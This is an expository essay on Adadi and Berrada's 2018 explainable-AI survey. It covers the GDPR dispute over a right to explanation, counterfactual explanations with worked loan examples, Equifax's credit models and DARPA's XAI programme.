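# The GDPR, DARPA and the demand for explanation in Amina Adadi's 2018 survey of explainable AI

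## The 2018 survey and its case for explanation

Explainable AI (XAI) is research that aims to make the results of AI systems understandable to people. The problem is about as old as AI itself. Holzinger, Biemann and colleagues (2017) recall in *What do we need to build explainable AI systems* that early programs applied logical rules to symbols a person could read, which gave users a trace of the steps. Most current systems learn from data instead, and what they have learned is much harder to read.

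*Peeking Inside the Black-Box*, a 23-page survey by Amina Adadi and Mohammed Berrada of Sidi Mohammed Ben Abdellah University in Fez, Morocco, offers researchers and practitioners an "entry point" to explainable AI (XAI), which it describes as young and growing fast. The journal IEEE Access published it in September 2018, four months after the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, began to apply. DARPA, the agency that funds research for the US military, already had its own XAI programme. The following account of the survey's contents is based on its abstract, its reference list and later descriptions by scholars.

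### Black-box models and how people explain them

A black-box model is one whose route from input to output people cannot readily follow, even if nothing in it is secret. By contrast, a bank that uses a traditional scorecard adds up a loan applicant's points on each line and refuses anyone below a cut-off. Miller (2020), in *Explainable AI in Practice*, a presentation on the credit bureau Equifax's methods, gives a typical line: applicants in the base band of some characteristic get 0 points, and those in the next three bands get 40, 60 and 75. A refused applicant who asks why can see on which lines she lost points.

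Now suppose the bank switches to a neural network. Mostowy (2020) explains how one works in *Explaining Opaque AI Decisions, Legally*. The network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every signal it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and sends a signal onward if the sum crosses a threshold. In training, software compares the network's output with the right answer for each past case and slightly adjusts all the weights and thresholds, repeating this until accuracy stops improving. Mostowy's example is a small network that reads handwritten digits. It has 784 inputs, two middle layers of 16 neurons each and 10 outputs, which makes 784 × 16 + 16 × 16 + 16 × 10 = 12,960 weights.

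Seeing every weight in the bank's network would not help the applicant understand its decision. No single weight measures how much her income counted, and the effect of one more missed payment depends on everything else in her file. The bank's engineers would not understand much more. Mostowy notes that neurons often come to respond to patterns that mean nothing to a person, and even the designers cannot tell whether such a pattern is useful or nonsense.

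The bank can choose a model that people can read from the start, such as the scorecard or a small decision tree, or it can keep the network and use a separate method to explain its results afterwards. Holzinger and colleagues call the first approach ante-hoc and the second post-hoc. Their example of a post-hoc method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations). Applied to the loan, LIME would make many slightly altered copies of the applicant's file, collect the network's score for each, and fit a simple model to those scores. The simple model approximates the network only for files like hers, but its few weights indicate what counted most in her case, perhaps two missed payments and a short time in her job. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) concludes that such explanations are useful but "can be inconsistent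 or misleading".

Adadi and Berrada sorted explanation methods into a scheme that Brkan and Bonnet (2020), a lawyer and a computer scientist, describe in *Legal and Technical Feasibility of the GDPR's Quest for Explanation*. Some models can be understood without a separate method. For the rest, global methods explain the logic of a whole model, and local methods explain one decision. Some methods work only on one type of model, while model-agnostic methods work on any. The model-agnostic methods fall into four families. Visualisation shows the patterns inside a network. Knowledge extraction builds a readable model that approximates the unreadable one. Influence methods change the inputs and measure the effect. Example-based methods explain by comparison with other cases, and include counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change in a person's data that would have changed the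 decision.

The survey defines the field more loosely than this scheme does. Adadi and Berrada use "XAI" to refer to movements, initiatives and efforts that respond to worries about transparency and trust, "more than to a formal technical concept". *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) still uses that definition. Its weakness is that it defines the field by its aim without providing a test of whether a given method has achieved that aim.

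### Why explain at all?

Adadi and Berrada write in their abstract that explanation is recognised as indispensable, the "sine qua non for AI to continue making steady progress without disruption". Whether this is plausible depends on what counts as progress. If it means better performance, there is reason for doubt. Performance had been rising without explanation, and Holzinger and colleagues had already pointed out that the best-performing methods, including deep learning, are often the least transparent.

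The claim is easier to defend if progress means wider use. The abstract describes the lack of transparency as an obstacle to using AI systems, and a hospital or a bank can turn down a model that nobody on its staff can check. But whether explainability leads to wider use is an empirical question, and the evidence was thin. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) warns that the benefits of explainability "still need to be proven in practice".

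The survey's more lasting contribution is a list of four reasons for wanting explanations, which Brkan and Bonnet summarise as justifying results, controlling a system's behaviour, improving models and gaining knowledge.

Justification is the reason closest to the law. According to *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering* (2023), it requires an account of how inputs are connected to outputs, including which features of a case determined the result and how large a change would have produced a different one, but not an account of the model's components. Adadi and Berrada made the same distinction in a passage that Brkan and Bonnet quote, writing that people who ask for an explanation want the "reasons or justifications for that particular outcome" more than a description of the "inner workings or the logic of reasoning behind the decision-making process".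 This is surely right for the refused borrower, who has no use for 12,960 weights.

Yet the phrase "reasons or justifications" covers two things, and a system can provide one without the other. Brkan and Bonnet define an explanation as a description of how a decision came about and a justification as a description of why it was correct, though they admit that the boundary is blurred. If an explanation shows that the bank's network marked the applicant down for her postcode, it explains the refusal and may also give her the best ground for contesting it. The legal interest in explanation is largely in exposing such problems. Brkan and Bonnet describe its purpose as letting people understand the reasons for a decision and preventing discrimination and other unlawful results. Companies often have a different aim. In *Questioning the AI* (2020), product teams worried that users trusted their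 systems too little, and they looked to explanations to improve adoption. An explanation that wins trust and one that exposes a fault both come under "justify", but a business has much more incentive to produce the first.

Justification involves one party owing reasons to another, so a legislature can make it a legal duty. The GDPR does this, whatever its exact scope, by requiring "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The survey's other three reasons for explanation mostly serve the people who build the systems.

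Control means finding and correcting mistakes. The law has some bearing on this, since the person affected by a decision may be the one who spots the error. Participants in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) saw explanations as a way to discover, for instance, that wrong data had produced a poor credit score. "You need the explanation to make the appeal," one of them said. Most control, though, is debugging. *Global Model Interpretation via Recursive Partitioning* (2018), which the survey cites, gives an example. A model sorted articles about Christianity from articles about atheism, and a tree-shaped summary of its behaviour showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "rutgers" and "com". These words have nothing to do with religion, so the model would probably fail on articles from elsewhere.

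Repairing that model would count as improvement, the third reason, so the two reasons overlap in practice. Practitioners in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) gave their motives for using explanations of language software, and several fitted two of the survey's categories at once. Most of the motives, including user trust and compliance with legislation, came under justification. One participant's wish to debug a model came under control.

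Gaining knowledge is the reason furthest from any legal duty. Brkan and Bonnet's example is AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in all but one game of their match. Players learned from those games. Brkan and Bonnet fairly ask whether people learned by examining AlphaGo's reasoning or by watching its moves and drawing their own, possibly mistaken, conclusions. If they only watched the moves, XAI contributed little to the new knowledge.

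Later writers have kept the survey's four reasons for explanation but rearranged them. *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (2024) combines them with another set of goals and regroups them as safety, trustworthiness, troubleshooting and knowledge discovery. Lawyers have relied on the survey less. Mostowy cites it for the spread of AI and for the term "black box", but bases his legal argument on other sources.

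### Medicine, credit, sentencing and cars

The demand for explanation was strongest in areas where a wrong decision could do serious harm. The survey cites work on several such areas, and the people who need the explanation differ from area to area.

In medicine, explanations are first of all for the doctor. Holzinger and colleagues imagine clinicians working alongside AI systems that sometimes overrule them, and argue that these clinicians must be able to retrace a machine's decision on demand. They do not ask for everything to be explained all the time, and they concede that human experts are often unable or unwilling to explain their own decisions. They give the GDPR as a major motive and cite DARPA's programme as a sign of the topic's importance. They also see an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability, since deep networks are more accurate than decision trees but less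 clear.

Che, Purushotham and Liu (2017), in *Interpretable Deep Models for ICU Outcome Prediction*, tried to avoid that tension. Their method, interpretable mimic learning, trains a set of decision trees to reproduce what a deep network has learned. They tested it on children in intensive care with acute lung injury, predicting which of them would die and how many days each would spend off a ventilator. The trees outperformed the best existing methods on both tasks. A doctor who relies on the trees' predictions gets an explanation of the model actually in use. If the hospital used the network for predictions and the trees only to explain them, the explanation would be indirect. The trees still take some effort to interpret, because the method combines many of them. *Global Model Interpretation via Recursive Partitioning* also uses an intensive-care case, which shows what a doctor might do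 with an explanation. The strongest predictor of death that its method found in one network was a recent record of "convalescence and palliative care", which was associated with a mortality of 85.3%. A clinician can immediately see that this is sensible but of little help, since palliative care usually means that the medical team already expects the patient to die.

The difficulty persists in *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026), where the practical barrier is whether clinicians can audit the reasons for a high-risk rating. Clinicians check a prediction using an account of the patient's illness, and a ranked list of variables does not provide one, even when it is faithful to the model.

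In credit, the applicant wants to know what to change, the lender wants to defend its decisions, and the regulator wants to check them. The survey's references include a 2018 Explainable Machine Learning Challenge and Equifax's March 2018 announcement of NeuroDecision, a credit-scoring technology. Equifax (2018) stated that the main obstacle to neural networks in credit scoring had been the need to explain the basis for an outcome, "a necessary regulatory requirement". The GDPR did not yet apply in March, so lenders' interest in explanation did not begin with it.

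Miller's presentation explains how NeuroDecision, an ante-hoc method, works. Along a path from an input to the final score whose connections have weights a, b and c, a rise in the input pushes the score up if a × b × c is positive and down if it is negative. An ordinary network has paths of both kinds for the same input, so the same change can help one applicant and hurt another. Equifax adds a penalty during training that eliminates the negative paths, so that each input can move the score in only one direction, a property called monotonicity. Some inputs don't naturally fit this rule. For example, defaults are lowest among customers who use around 10% of their credit limit, and higher among those who use less or more. Equifax splits this input at that point into two inputs, each with a single direction.

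The accuracy results are modest. Miller compared the method with existing scorecards on two British samples, using the Gini coefficient, which measures how well a score separates people who default from people who repay (100 is perfect, 0 is chance).

| Model | Prime borrowers, later period | Subprime borrowers, later period |
|---|---|---|
| Existing scorecard | 55.80 | 32.86 |
| Unconstrained neural network | 55.40 | 31.05 |
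| NeuroDecision, with regularisation | 56.49 | 30.45 |

Among prime borrowers, those with good credit records, the readable network did slightly better than either rival. Among subprime borrowers it did worst, though Miller cautions that this result may be unreliable, and on held-out cases from the original period it beat the scorecard by 34.19 to 31.50. These results, which come from the company's own tests, suggest that the tension Holzinger and colleagues describe is weak in credit data, where the unconstrained network gained nothing over a plain scorecard on later cases. Equifax has since gone further, calling such models "fully explainable" in *NeuroDecision Technology and xAI for Credit Risk Management* (2024). That description is generous, because monotonicity fixes the direction of each input's effect but not its size, which can still depend on the rest of the file.

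The survey's references on criminal sentencing include Lightbourne's *Damned Lies & Criminal Sentencing Using Evidence-Based Tools* (2017). Courts in the United States have used software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and Mostowy cites the news organisation ProPublica's 2016 finding that one such tool discriminated against Black people. A defendant needs an explanation to contest a score, and a judge needs one to decide how much weight to give the score. Neither explanation would have revealed the discrimination ProPublica found, because it is a pattern across many defendants and each individual score may look reasonable. Detecting it requires an auditor with access to many cases. The survey also cites several papers by Tan on auditing black-box models for bias using a transparent model that imitates the opaque one, much as Che and colleagues' trees imitate their network.

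Several groups have an interest in explanations of self-driving cars, starting with the engineers. Among the survey's references, Bojarski (2017) concerns how a deep neural network steers a car after end-to-end learning, in which a single network turns camera images into steering commands. Haspiel (2018) deals with explanations as a way to build trust in automated vehicles, which is the passenger's concern. A participant in *EUCA* (2021), a study of what ordinary users want from explanations, would want to know what the car was "thinking" before riding in it. The survey also cites a 2018 CNN report that Uber had shut down its self-driving operations in Arizona, a reminder that public authorities and the people on the road have an interest as well.

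People hurt in a crash perhaps have the strongest claim to an explanation, but data protection law may not entitle them to one. Brkan and Bonnet describe a self-driving car that misjudges its braking distance on an icy road and severely injures a passenger. The car used only data about the weather, the state of the road, the distance to other vehicles and the grip of its tyres. None of this is personal data, so the GDPR does not apply and gives the passenger no right to an explanation. Brkan and Bonnet would extend that right to anyone significantly affected by an algorithmic decision, whatever data went into it.

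## The GDPR and the dispute over a right to explanation, 2016–2018

The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016 but gave organisations until 25 May 2018 to prepare. In those two years lawyers and computer scientists argued over whether it would entitle people to an explanation of automated decisions about them. The answer depended on a few provisions and how they refer to one another.

### What the regulation provides

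Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A bank makes such a decision when its software refuses a loan and nobody reviews the result. The wording leaves open whether the applicant has to invoke this right or the bank must avoid such decisions from the start. Brkan (2018), in *Do Algorithms Rule the World?*, argues that the bank must avoid them, since otherwise a person who failed to object could face a fully automated decision with no safeguards.

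Article 22(2) then makes exceptions for solely automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, that EU or national law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. The contract exception matters most for lending, and its scope depends on how strictly "necessary" is read. A bank has to assess an applicant's risk before it lends, but a clerk could do that, so on a strict reading the exception would cover almost nothing. Brkan expects "necessary" to come to mean something closer to "enabling".

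An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must provide the safeguards in Article 22(3). These are "at least" the right to obtain human intervention, to express one's point of view and to contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards. Article 22 does not mention explanation.

Articles 13 to 15 all require, in the same words, that an organisation disclose its use of automated decision-making and give "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and "envisaged consequences" for the person. Article 13 applies when the organisation collects data from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks. The duties in Articles 13 and 14 arise around the time of collection, but a person can make a request under Article 15 at any time, including after a refusal.

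Explanation appears only in Recital 71, which repeats the safeguards of Article 22(3) almost word for word and adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". A recital is an introductory passage in an EU law. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, quote a 1989 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice that a recital can help to interpret a rule but "cannot in itself constitute such a rule". A refused applicant therefore has to show that one of the articles contains the right, and can use Recital 71 to support that reading.

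Wachter and colleagues trace the phrase through the drafts. The European Commission's 2012 proposal contained no right to explanation. The European Parliament wanted to put one in the binding article on profiling. The Council, which represents the national governments, suggested moving it to a recital, and the final text did so.

### Does a right follow from the articles?

Goodman and Flaxman (2016) started the dispute with a short workshop paper, *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*. They wrote that the GDPR would "effectively create" a right to ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision. They based this on the binding text of Article 22, which requires safeguards, and Articles 13 and 14, which entitle people to meaningful information about the logic involved. They did not rely on Recital 71, and noted that recitals are not law.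 For a model that works by finding correlations, they argued that an explanation should at least tell a person which features matter most to the prediction and whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan for a member of a minority. Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, also built on Articles 13 to 15. They accepted that no single provision is labelled a "right to explanation" but denied that the right is "illusory".

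Goodman and Flaxman do not show that the articles require anything about an individual decision. Both of their questions are about the model in general, and a bank could answer them in a leaflet without looking at any customer's file.

Wachter and colleagues argue that the GDPR guarantees only a "right to be informed" about how an automated decision system works in general. For example, before a lender scores an applicant, it can tell her what types of data the system uses, what general rules it follows and what the score is for. After scoring her, it can also tell her which facts counted in her case and how heavily, but on their reading the GDPR does not guarantee her this.

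They argue that Articles 13 and 14 cannot cover explanations of individual decisions, because the duty to inform applies before any decision is made. Article 15 is harder for them to rule out, since a person can use it after a refusal. They reply that it has the same wording as the other two articles, that "envisaged consequences" refers to the future, and that EU countries had mostly limited a similar right in the GDPR's predecessor, the 1995 Data Protection Directive, to general information about the system. In Article 22(3), they think the drafting history suggests that legislators left explanation out on purpose. They add that it would be unfair to fine an organisation for neglecting a duty that the law never clearly set out. This point carries some weight, because GDPR fines can reach €20 million or 4% of global revenue, whichever is greater.

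Wachter and colleagues' case is convincing for Articles 13 and 14 but less so for Article 15. They concede that the wording alone does not settle what Article 15 covers, and practice under the old directive is weak evidence because courts had rarely tested it. They also accept that a court could interpret the "suitable measures" required by Article 22(3) as including a right to explanation.

Brkan argues that the Court of Justice should derive a right to explanation by reading Article 22, Articles 13 to 15 and Recital 71 together. The Court had used this method in its *Google Spain* judgment, where it combined a right of access with a right to object and arrived at what became known as the right to be forgotten. Brkan's best argument is that the right to contest a decision would be "an empty shell" without reasons, because an applicant who knows only that the bank has refused her cannot say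 what the bank got wrong. The words "at least" in Article 22(3) leave room for a further safeguard. Brkan also concludes from the drafting history that legislators who disagreed about the right put it in a recital as a compromise and left the decision to the Court. If the Court will not recognise a general right, she would still want one for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. She and Bonnet kept to the combined reading in their 2020 article.

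Two of her opponents answered the point about contesting in a 2017 paper, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In it, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell note that the GDPR never links explanation to the right to contest. Articles 13 to 15 refer to the first and fourth paragraphs of Article 22 but not the third, so an organisation apparently need not tell people that they can contest a decision. They add that if a human decides a contested case afresh, an explanation of the discarded decision will make no practical difference to the new one.

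This answer shows that legislators did not spell out the link, but not how an applicant could contest a refusal she does not understand. The sceptics have the stronger argument on the wording, but Brkan has the stronger one on the purpose of Article 22(3), and the Court of Justice has often interpreted data protection law by its purpose. Guidance from the Article 29 Working Party, the body of national data protection authorities, partly supported both sides. According to Wachter and colleagues, it stated that Article 15 calls for information about consequences "rather than an explanation of a particular decision", but also stressed that people need to understand a decision to contest it. The Court did not take up the question until its Dun and Bradstreet judgment of 2025.

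The two sides were closer on what people should be told. Brkan thought the organisation should ideally disclose the input data, the factors that influenced the decision, their relative importance and a reasonable explanation in words of why it reached that decision. She doubted that the factors and their importance would usually be available, and expected people to get a written statement of the crucial reasons. Wachter and colleagues denied that the GDPR already contained a right to explanation, but they too proposed legislative steps to make automated decisions more transparent and accountable.

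### Who could use the right, and would it help?

Even on Brkan's reading, the right would cover few decisions. It would apply only to decisions that use personal data, so the passenger in Brkan and Bonnet's self-driving car would have no right to an explanation. The decision would also have to be solely automated. Brkan argues that a decision still falls under Article 22 if an employee merely rubber-stamps the machine's result, and falls outside it only if a human assesses the substance. This test matters because, as Edwards and Veale (2018) observe in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, systems used in important areas such as credit, employment and criminal justice are rarely fully automated, although the human's part is often nominal.

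What counts as a significant effect is just as uncertain. The GDPR's examples are the refusal of an online credit application and automated recruitment. Whether advertising can qualify is disputed. Edwards and Veale recall a well-known case in which adverts offering help with criminal arrests went to people with "black-sounding" names. One such advert may have little effect on the person who sees it, but thousands of them may harm a whole group. Article 22 is poorly suited to group harm because it concerns decisions about individuals. For the same reason, it may not cover a seller who sets a price for everyone in an income bracket, although Brkan would treat such a decision as a bundle of individual ones.

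France's Digital Republic Act of 2016, which Edwards and Veale compare with the GDPR, avoids these limits. Its right to explanation applies even when an algorithm only assisted an official. People can ask for the parameters that the system applied to their own case and, where appropriate, the weights. But the right covers only public administration, so it would not help someone refused a loan by a private bank.

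Edwards and Veale also raise a more basic objection, which would apply even to a clear and broad right. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), they warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right to information seems to offer a remedy but leaves people no better off. Their later article gives the reasons. The person affected has to request an explanation and act on it, and requests for one's own data are already so laborious that mainly journalists and insiders use them effectively. The explanation also comes after the harm and, as with the sentencing scores, may not reveal a bias that only a comparison of many cases would show.

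A simulation by Goodman and Flaxman illustrates this last point. They generated samples of 500 loan applicants, each with a 95% chance of repaying, whatever their race. Their imaginary lender lends only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval for an applicant's chance of repaying is above 90%. White applicants always get their loans. When non-white people make up less than 30% of the population, the lender refuses them, even if their files contain no mistakes, because it has seen too few of them to be confident that they will repay.

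Edwards and Veale would therefore put more effort into building better systems and into giving regulators and civil society groups the means to examine those systems as a whole. The GDPR offers some tools for this, including certification schemes and data protection impact assessments, in which an organisation studies the risks of its processing. Their argument is about priorities and is compatible with Brkan's view of the law. The GDPR did not yet apply when Edwards and Veale wrote, so they based their doubts about how people would use a right to explanation on experience with older rights.

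### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter and colleagues maintained that the GDPR contains no binding right to explanation, but proposed that organisations give counterfactual explanations anyway, for both favourable and unfavourable decisions and whether or not a human took part. In their example, a bank tells a refused applicant that she earns £30,000 and would have got the loan on £45,000. She does not need to know how the model works, and the bank discloses little that a competitor could use.

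To find such a statement, software searches for an altered version of the applicant's file that gets the desired score and differs as little as possible from the original. In the paper's formula, x is the original file, x′ the altered one, f the model, y′ the desired score and d the distance between the two files:

min over x′, max over λ, of: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is large when the altered file's score is far from the desired score, and the second is large when the file has changed a lot. The number λ sets the balance between them. Keeping the model fixed, the software starts with some value of λ, finds the x′ that minimizes the sum, then raises λ and repeats until the score is close enough to the target.

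The result depends heavily on how one measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes in all the variables, after dividing each by that variable's median absolute deviation (MAD):

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The MAD of income is the median of the gaps between people's incomes and the median income in the data. Dividing by the MAD puts pounds and years on a common scale. Adding up absolute changes, rather than squared ones, favours solutions that alter only one or two variables, which are the easiest to explain.

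Suppose a bank's model gives 2 points for each £1,000 of income and 4 points for each year in the current job, and takes off 5 points for each £1,000 of card debt. (A real model would be far more complicated, but the search works the same way.) The bank lends to applicants who score at least 50 points. An applicant earns £30,000, has been in her job for one year and owes £6,000, so she scores 60 + 4 − 30 = 34 and is 16 points short. Suppose also that the MADs are £8,000 for income, 3 years for time in the job and £2,000 for debt. She could make up the 16 points by changing any one of the three.

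| Change that brings the score to 50 | Distance |
|---|---|
| Income rises by £8,000, to £38,000 | 8,000 / 8,000 = 1.00 |
| Time in job rises by 4 years, to 5 years | 4 / 3 = 1.33 |
| Debt falls by £3,200, to £2,800 | 3,200 / 2,000 = 1.60 |

The rise in income is the smallest of the three changes, and no combination of them is smaller. With λ at 0.01, the search stops short, at an income of about £36,440 and a score of 46.9. With λ at 1, it reaches an income of £37,984 and a score of 49.97. The bank can round these figures and tell the applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of £38,000.

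This is useful if the bank has recorded her income wrongly, because she knows which entry to check and has grounds to contest the refusal. It is less reliable as advice because it leaves out the other two routes, and paying off £3,200 of debt may be much easier for her than getting a large pay rise. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several different counterfactuals for this reason.

The method also treats the variables as independent. If the applicant moves to a new job that pays £38,000, her time in the job drops to zero and her score is 76 + 0 − 30 = 46. The bank would refuse her again, even though she followed the explanation. The bank could also have changed its model by then. Wachter and colleagues suggest that an organisation could commit by contract to giving the favourable result to anyone who meets the stated condition within a set period.

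A counterfactual can also fail to reveal discrimination. Suppose the model also adds 6 points for men. The woman's score is still 34, and if the distance measure counts a change of sex as one unit, the smallest change is still to raise her income to £38,000. A man with the same file would need only £35,000, but her explanation would not show this. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that if the closest counterfactual changes a person's race, the decision depended on race, but that a counterfactual which leaves race unchanged does not prove race was irrelevant.

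Their own experiment includes a case where the explanations did reveal bias. They trained a small neural network, with 941 weights, to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores, using data known to produce bias against Black students. They then asked what changes would give each of five students an average predicted grade. The two Black students would have needed a higher exam score and to be white, while the changes for the three white students did not involve race. The results depended on the distance measure used, and an earlier run with a cruder measure had produced impossible answers, including an earlier grade average of −1.6.

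### The survey's place in the dispute

Adadi and Berrada cite the counterfactual paper and class its method as example-based. Within the previous year, Wachter and colleagues had thought that their proposal fell outside the existing classifications of explanations. They had meant it to give people more than the GDPR guaranteed, whereas Adadi and Berrada present it as one technique among many. Judging by the survey's abstract and later descriptions of it, Adadi and Berrada do not take a side on whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation. Brkan and Bonnet use the survey for its account of the technical field but not for their legal argument.

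The survey's distinction between global and local explanations, however, closely matches the legal dispute. If the GDPR guarantees only a right to be informed, a bank can comply with a global explanation of how its model works, but if Brkan is right, the bank owes a rejected applicant a local explanation of why it turned her down. Adadi and Berrada remark that people want reasons for a particular outcome more than an account of a system's inner workings, which suggests that the narrower reading would give people the kind of explanation they want less.

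## DARPA's Explainable AI program and what followed

The US military wanted explanations for its own personnel, who had to decide when to rely on a machine, while European lawyers were debating what organisations owe the people they make decisions about. Adadi and Berrada cite several works related to this military interest: a 2004 paper on an Army training game, a 2017 DARPA perspective on AI by Prabhakar, a 2017 news report by Knight, and a description of DARPA's XAI programme by its manager, Gunning.

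### An Army training game

The game was Full Spectrum Command, which van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso describe in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (2004). A player commands about 120 simulated soldiers in urban combat by giving orders to platoons, and the software breaks each order down into movement orders for individual soldiers. If a platoon has to clear a building, for example, one squad secures the perimeter and the others assault the building floor by floor and room by room. The player may lose track of how a soldier's behaviour follows from the original order. Van Lent and colleagues worried that trainees would blame the software for failures their own orders had caused.

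After a mission the player can replay it, click on a soldier and choose from a fixed menu of questions about the platoon's mission, progress, organisation, numbers and ammunition. The software looks up that moment in a log of thousands of events and fills in a sentence template. It can state, for example, that clearing the building means securing the perimeter and then assaulting. It can't explain why the perimeter comes first, because its programmers gave it the sequence of steps without the reasons.

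The developers of this system, one of the first to be called "Explainable AI", had also built explanations for squads and smaller teams. They removed these because they wanted players to concentrate on platoons, and because the explanations had revealed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine.

Nobody had yet established whether the explanations helped. In a 2003 Army evaluation, 60% of the soldiers thought the game had high training value, but the results included nothing about the explanation feature.

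### The design of DARPA's programme

DARPA formulated its XAI programme in 2015, according to XAITK, the programme's software toolkit, and ran it from 2017 to 2021. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, who both worked on the programme, gives the fullest account of its design. Aha led the evaluation at the Naval Research Laboratory. Eleven teams built explainable systems, and a twelfth, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation.

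DARPA defined explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a user, describe their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in the future. This definition is more demanding than Adadi and Berrada's loose one, and easier to test, because an experimenter can ask users to predict what the system will do next and count how often they are right.

The teams followed three strategies. Some modified deep networks to learn more readable features or generate their own explanations. Others built models with a structure people could follow, such as models of cause and effect. The third strategy, model induction, approximates any black-box model with a readable one, as LIME does. DARPA hoped to offer developers a range of compromises between performance and explainability. Gunning and Aha illustrate the supposed trade-off with a graph that places deep learning at one end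 and decision trees at the other, but they call the graph "notional", and it plots no measurements.

DARPA had two kinds of user in mind. The first is an intelligence analyst who has to weed out false alarms among recommendations from software that searches huge amounts of video, images and text. The second is an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle on missions, then reviews its behaviour to decide which tasks to give it in future. The operator's case is similar to the Army game, except that the vehicle has learned its behaviour from data, so there is no programmer's list of tasks to look up.

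### Measuring whether an explanation helps

Gunning and Aha argue that no automatic score can show whether an explanation works, because that depends on how it helps the person receiving it. The evaluation plan therefore had people perform a task under four conditions: using the XAI system with full explanations, with partial explanations, and with none, and using a state-of-the-art system that could not produce explanations.

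Comparing the XAI system with and without explanations isolates the effect of the explanations. Comparing it with the ordinary system is just as important, because a team might sacrifice accuracy to make its model explainable. The explanations could then improve users' decisions, yet users could still be worse off than with a more accurate black box.

Experimenters asked users how clear and useful an explanation was, tested whether users could predict the system's behaviour in new situations, and recorded how well users did the task. They also assessed "appropriate trust", meaning that users relied on the system when it was right and doubted it when it was wrong. An explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, a fluent explanation might please an analyst but lead her to accept a false alarm.

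In the first phase, each team chose its own test problem and ran its own experiments, using the Naval Research Laboratory's framework as a template. This made it hard to compare results across teams.

### Teaching by example at Rutgers

The team at Rutgers University explained models by showing people well-chosen examples, a method called Bayesian teaching. The software takes a model's inference and searches the data for a small set of examples from which a person would be most likely to work out that inference. If θ is the correct account of the model and D a set of examples, it looks for a D that makes this probability high:

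P(θ | D) = P(D | θ) · P(θ) / Σ P(D | θ′) · P(θ′)

The sum runs over every account θ′ that the learner considers possible.

Suppose a model diagnoses a collapsed lung whenever the gap between the lung and the chest wall is at least 2 cm. Real image classifiers rarely follow such a simple rule. A doctor knows that the model uses a cut-off, but she thinks 1, 2 and 3 cm are equally likely. The software can show her two scans with the model's diagnosis for each.

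| Scans shown, with the model's verdict | Cut-offs still possible | Probability of the right one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm: healthy; 3.5 cm: collapsed | 1, 2 or 3 cm | 1/3 |
| 1.5 cm: healthy; 3.5 cm: collapsed | 2 or 3 cm | 1/2 |
| 1.5 cm: healthy; 2.5 cm: collapsed | 2 cm | 1 |

The doctor learns the whole rule from the two borderline scans and nothing from the most typical ones. The method depends on the software having a reasonable estimate of what she already believes. If she thinks the model uses something other than the gap, the same two scans may mislead her.

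Gunning and Aha report that in early experiments such examples helped people reason more accurately about a model on unfamiliar images and better judge when to trust it on familiar ones. Rutgers then worked with GE Healthcare on real scans for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), a common battlefield injury. Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a July 2021 presentation on the programme's results, reports that radiologists could predict the algorithm's diagnosis better than they could predict the condition itself. This suggests that they had learned something about the algorithm beyond their own medical knowledge. But Turek gives no scores and does not compare radiologists with and without examples, so it is unclear how much the examples contributed.

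### What the programme found

The programme's user studies had about 12,700 participants. Around 10,800 worked through an experiment unsupervised, for instance on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, and researchers guided the other 1,900. The studies provide a lot of evidence on how people react to explanations, but online participants may behave quite differently from an analyst whose mistake could lead to deaths.

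Turek reports that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. This is weak support for the programme's aim, since people can like an explanation that doesn't improve their judgement. Turek also reports that explanations improved people's results only if the task was hard enough for them to need help, and were most useful when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. If the AI is right, a user who accepts its answer does just as well without an explanation.

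Explanations could also make performance worse, because interpreting them took mental effort. This is a problem for the military, whose operators may have the least attention to spare when their decisions are hardest. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), who worked on one of the funded projects, concluded that explanations have to be "highly tailored to their scenario". If they are right, a method that helps a radiologist may need a lot of redesign before it helps a drone operator.

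In work by the University of California, Berkeley, people could also give a self-driving system written rules about things it had failed to learn, and their trust rose significantly more than with explanations alone. Turek reports that this advice made the car safer too, which is some reason to think the system deserved the added trust.

Developers saw some of the clearest benefits. Another Berkeley technique, Guided Zoom, checks whether an image classifier bases its answer on the same kind of evidence it relied on in training, and can correct the answer if not. It raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. These gains are small, but they are evidence against the idea that explainability must reduce performance. A team at Carnegie Mellon University built a tool for finding "poisoned" classifiers, in which an attacker has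 planted a hidden trigger that causes wrong answers. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than existing automated detectors alone.

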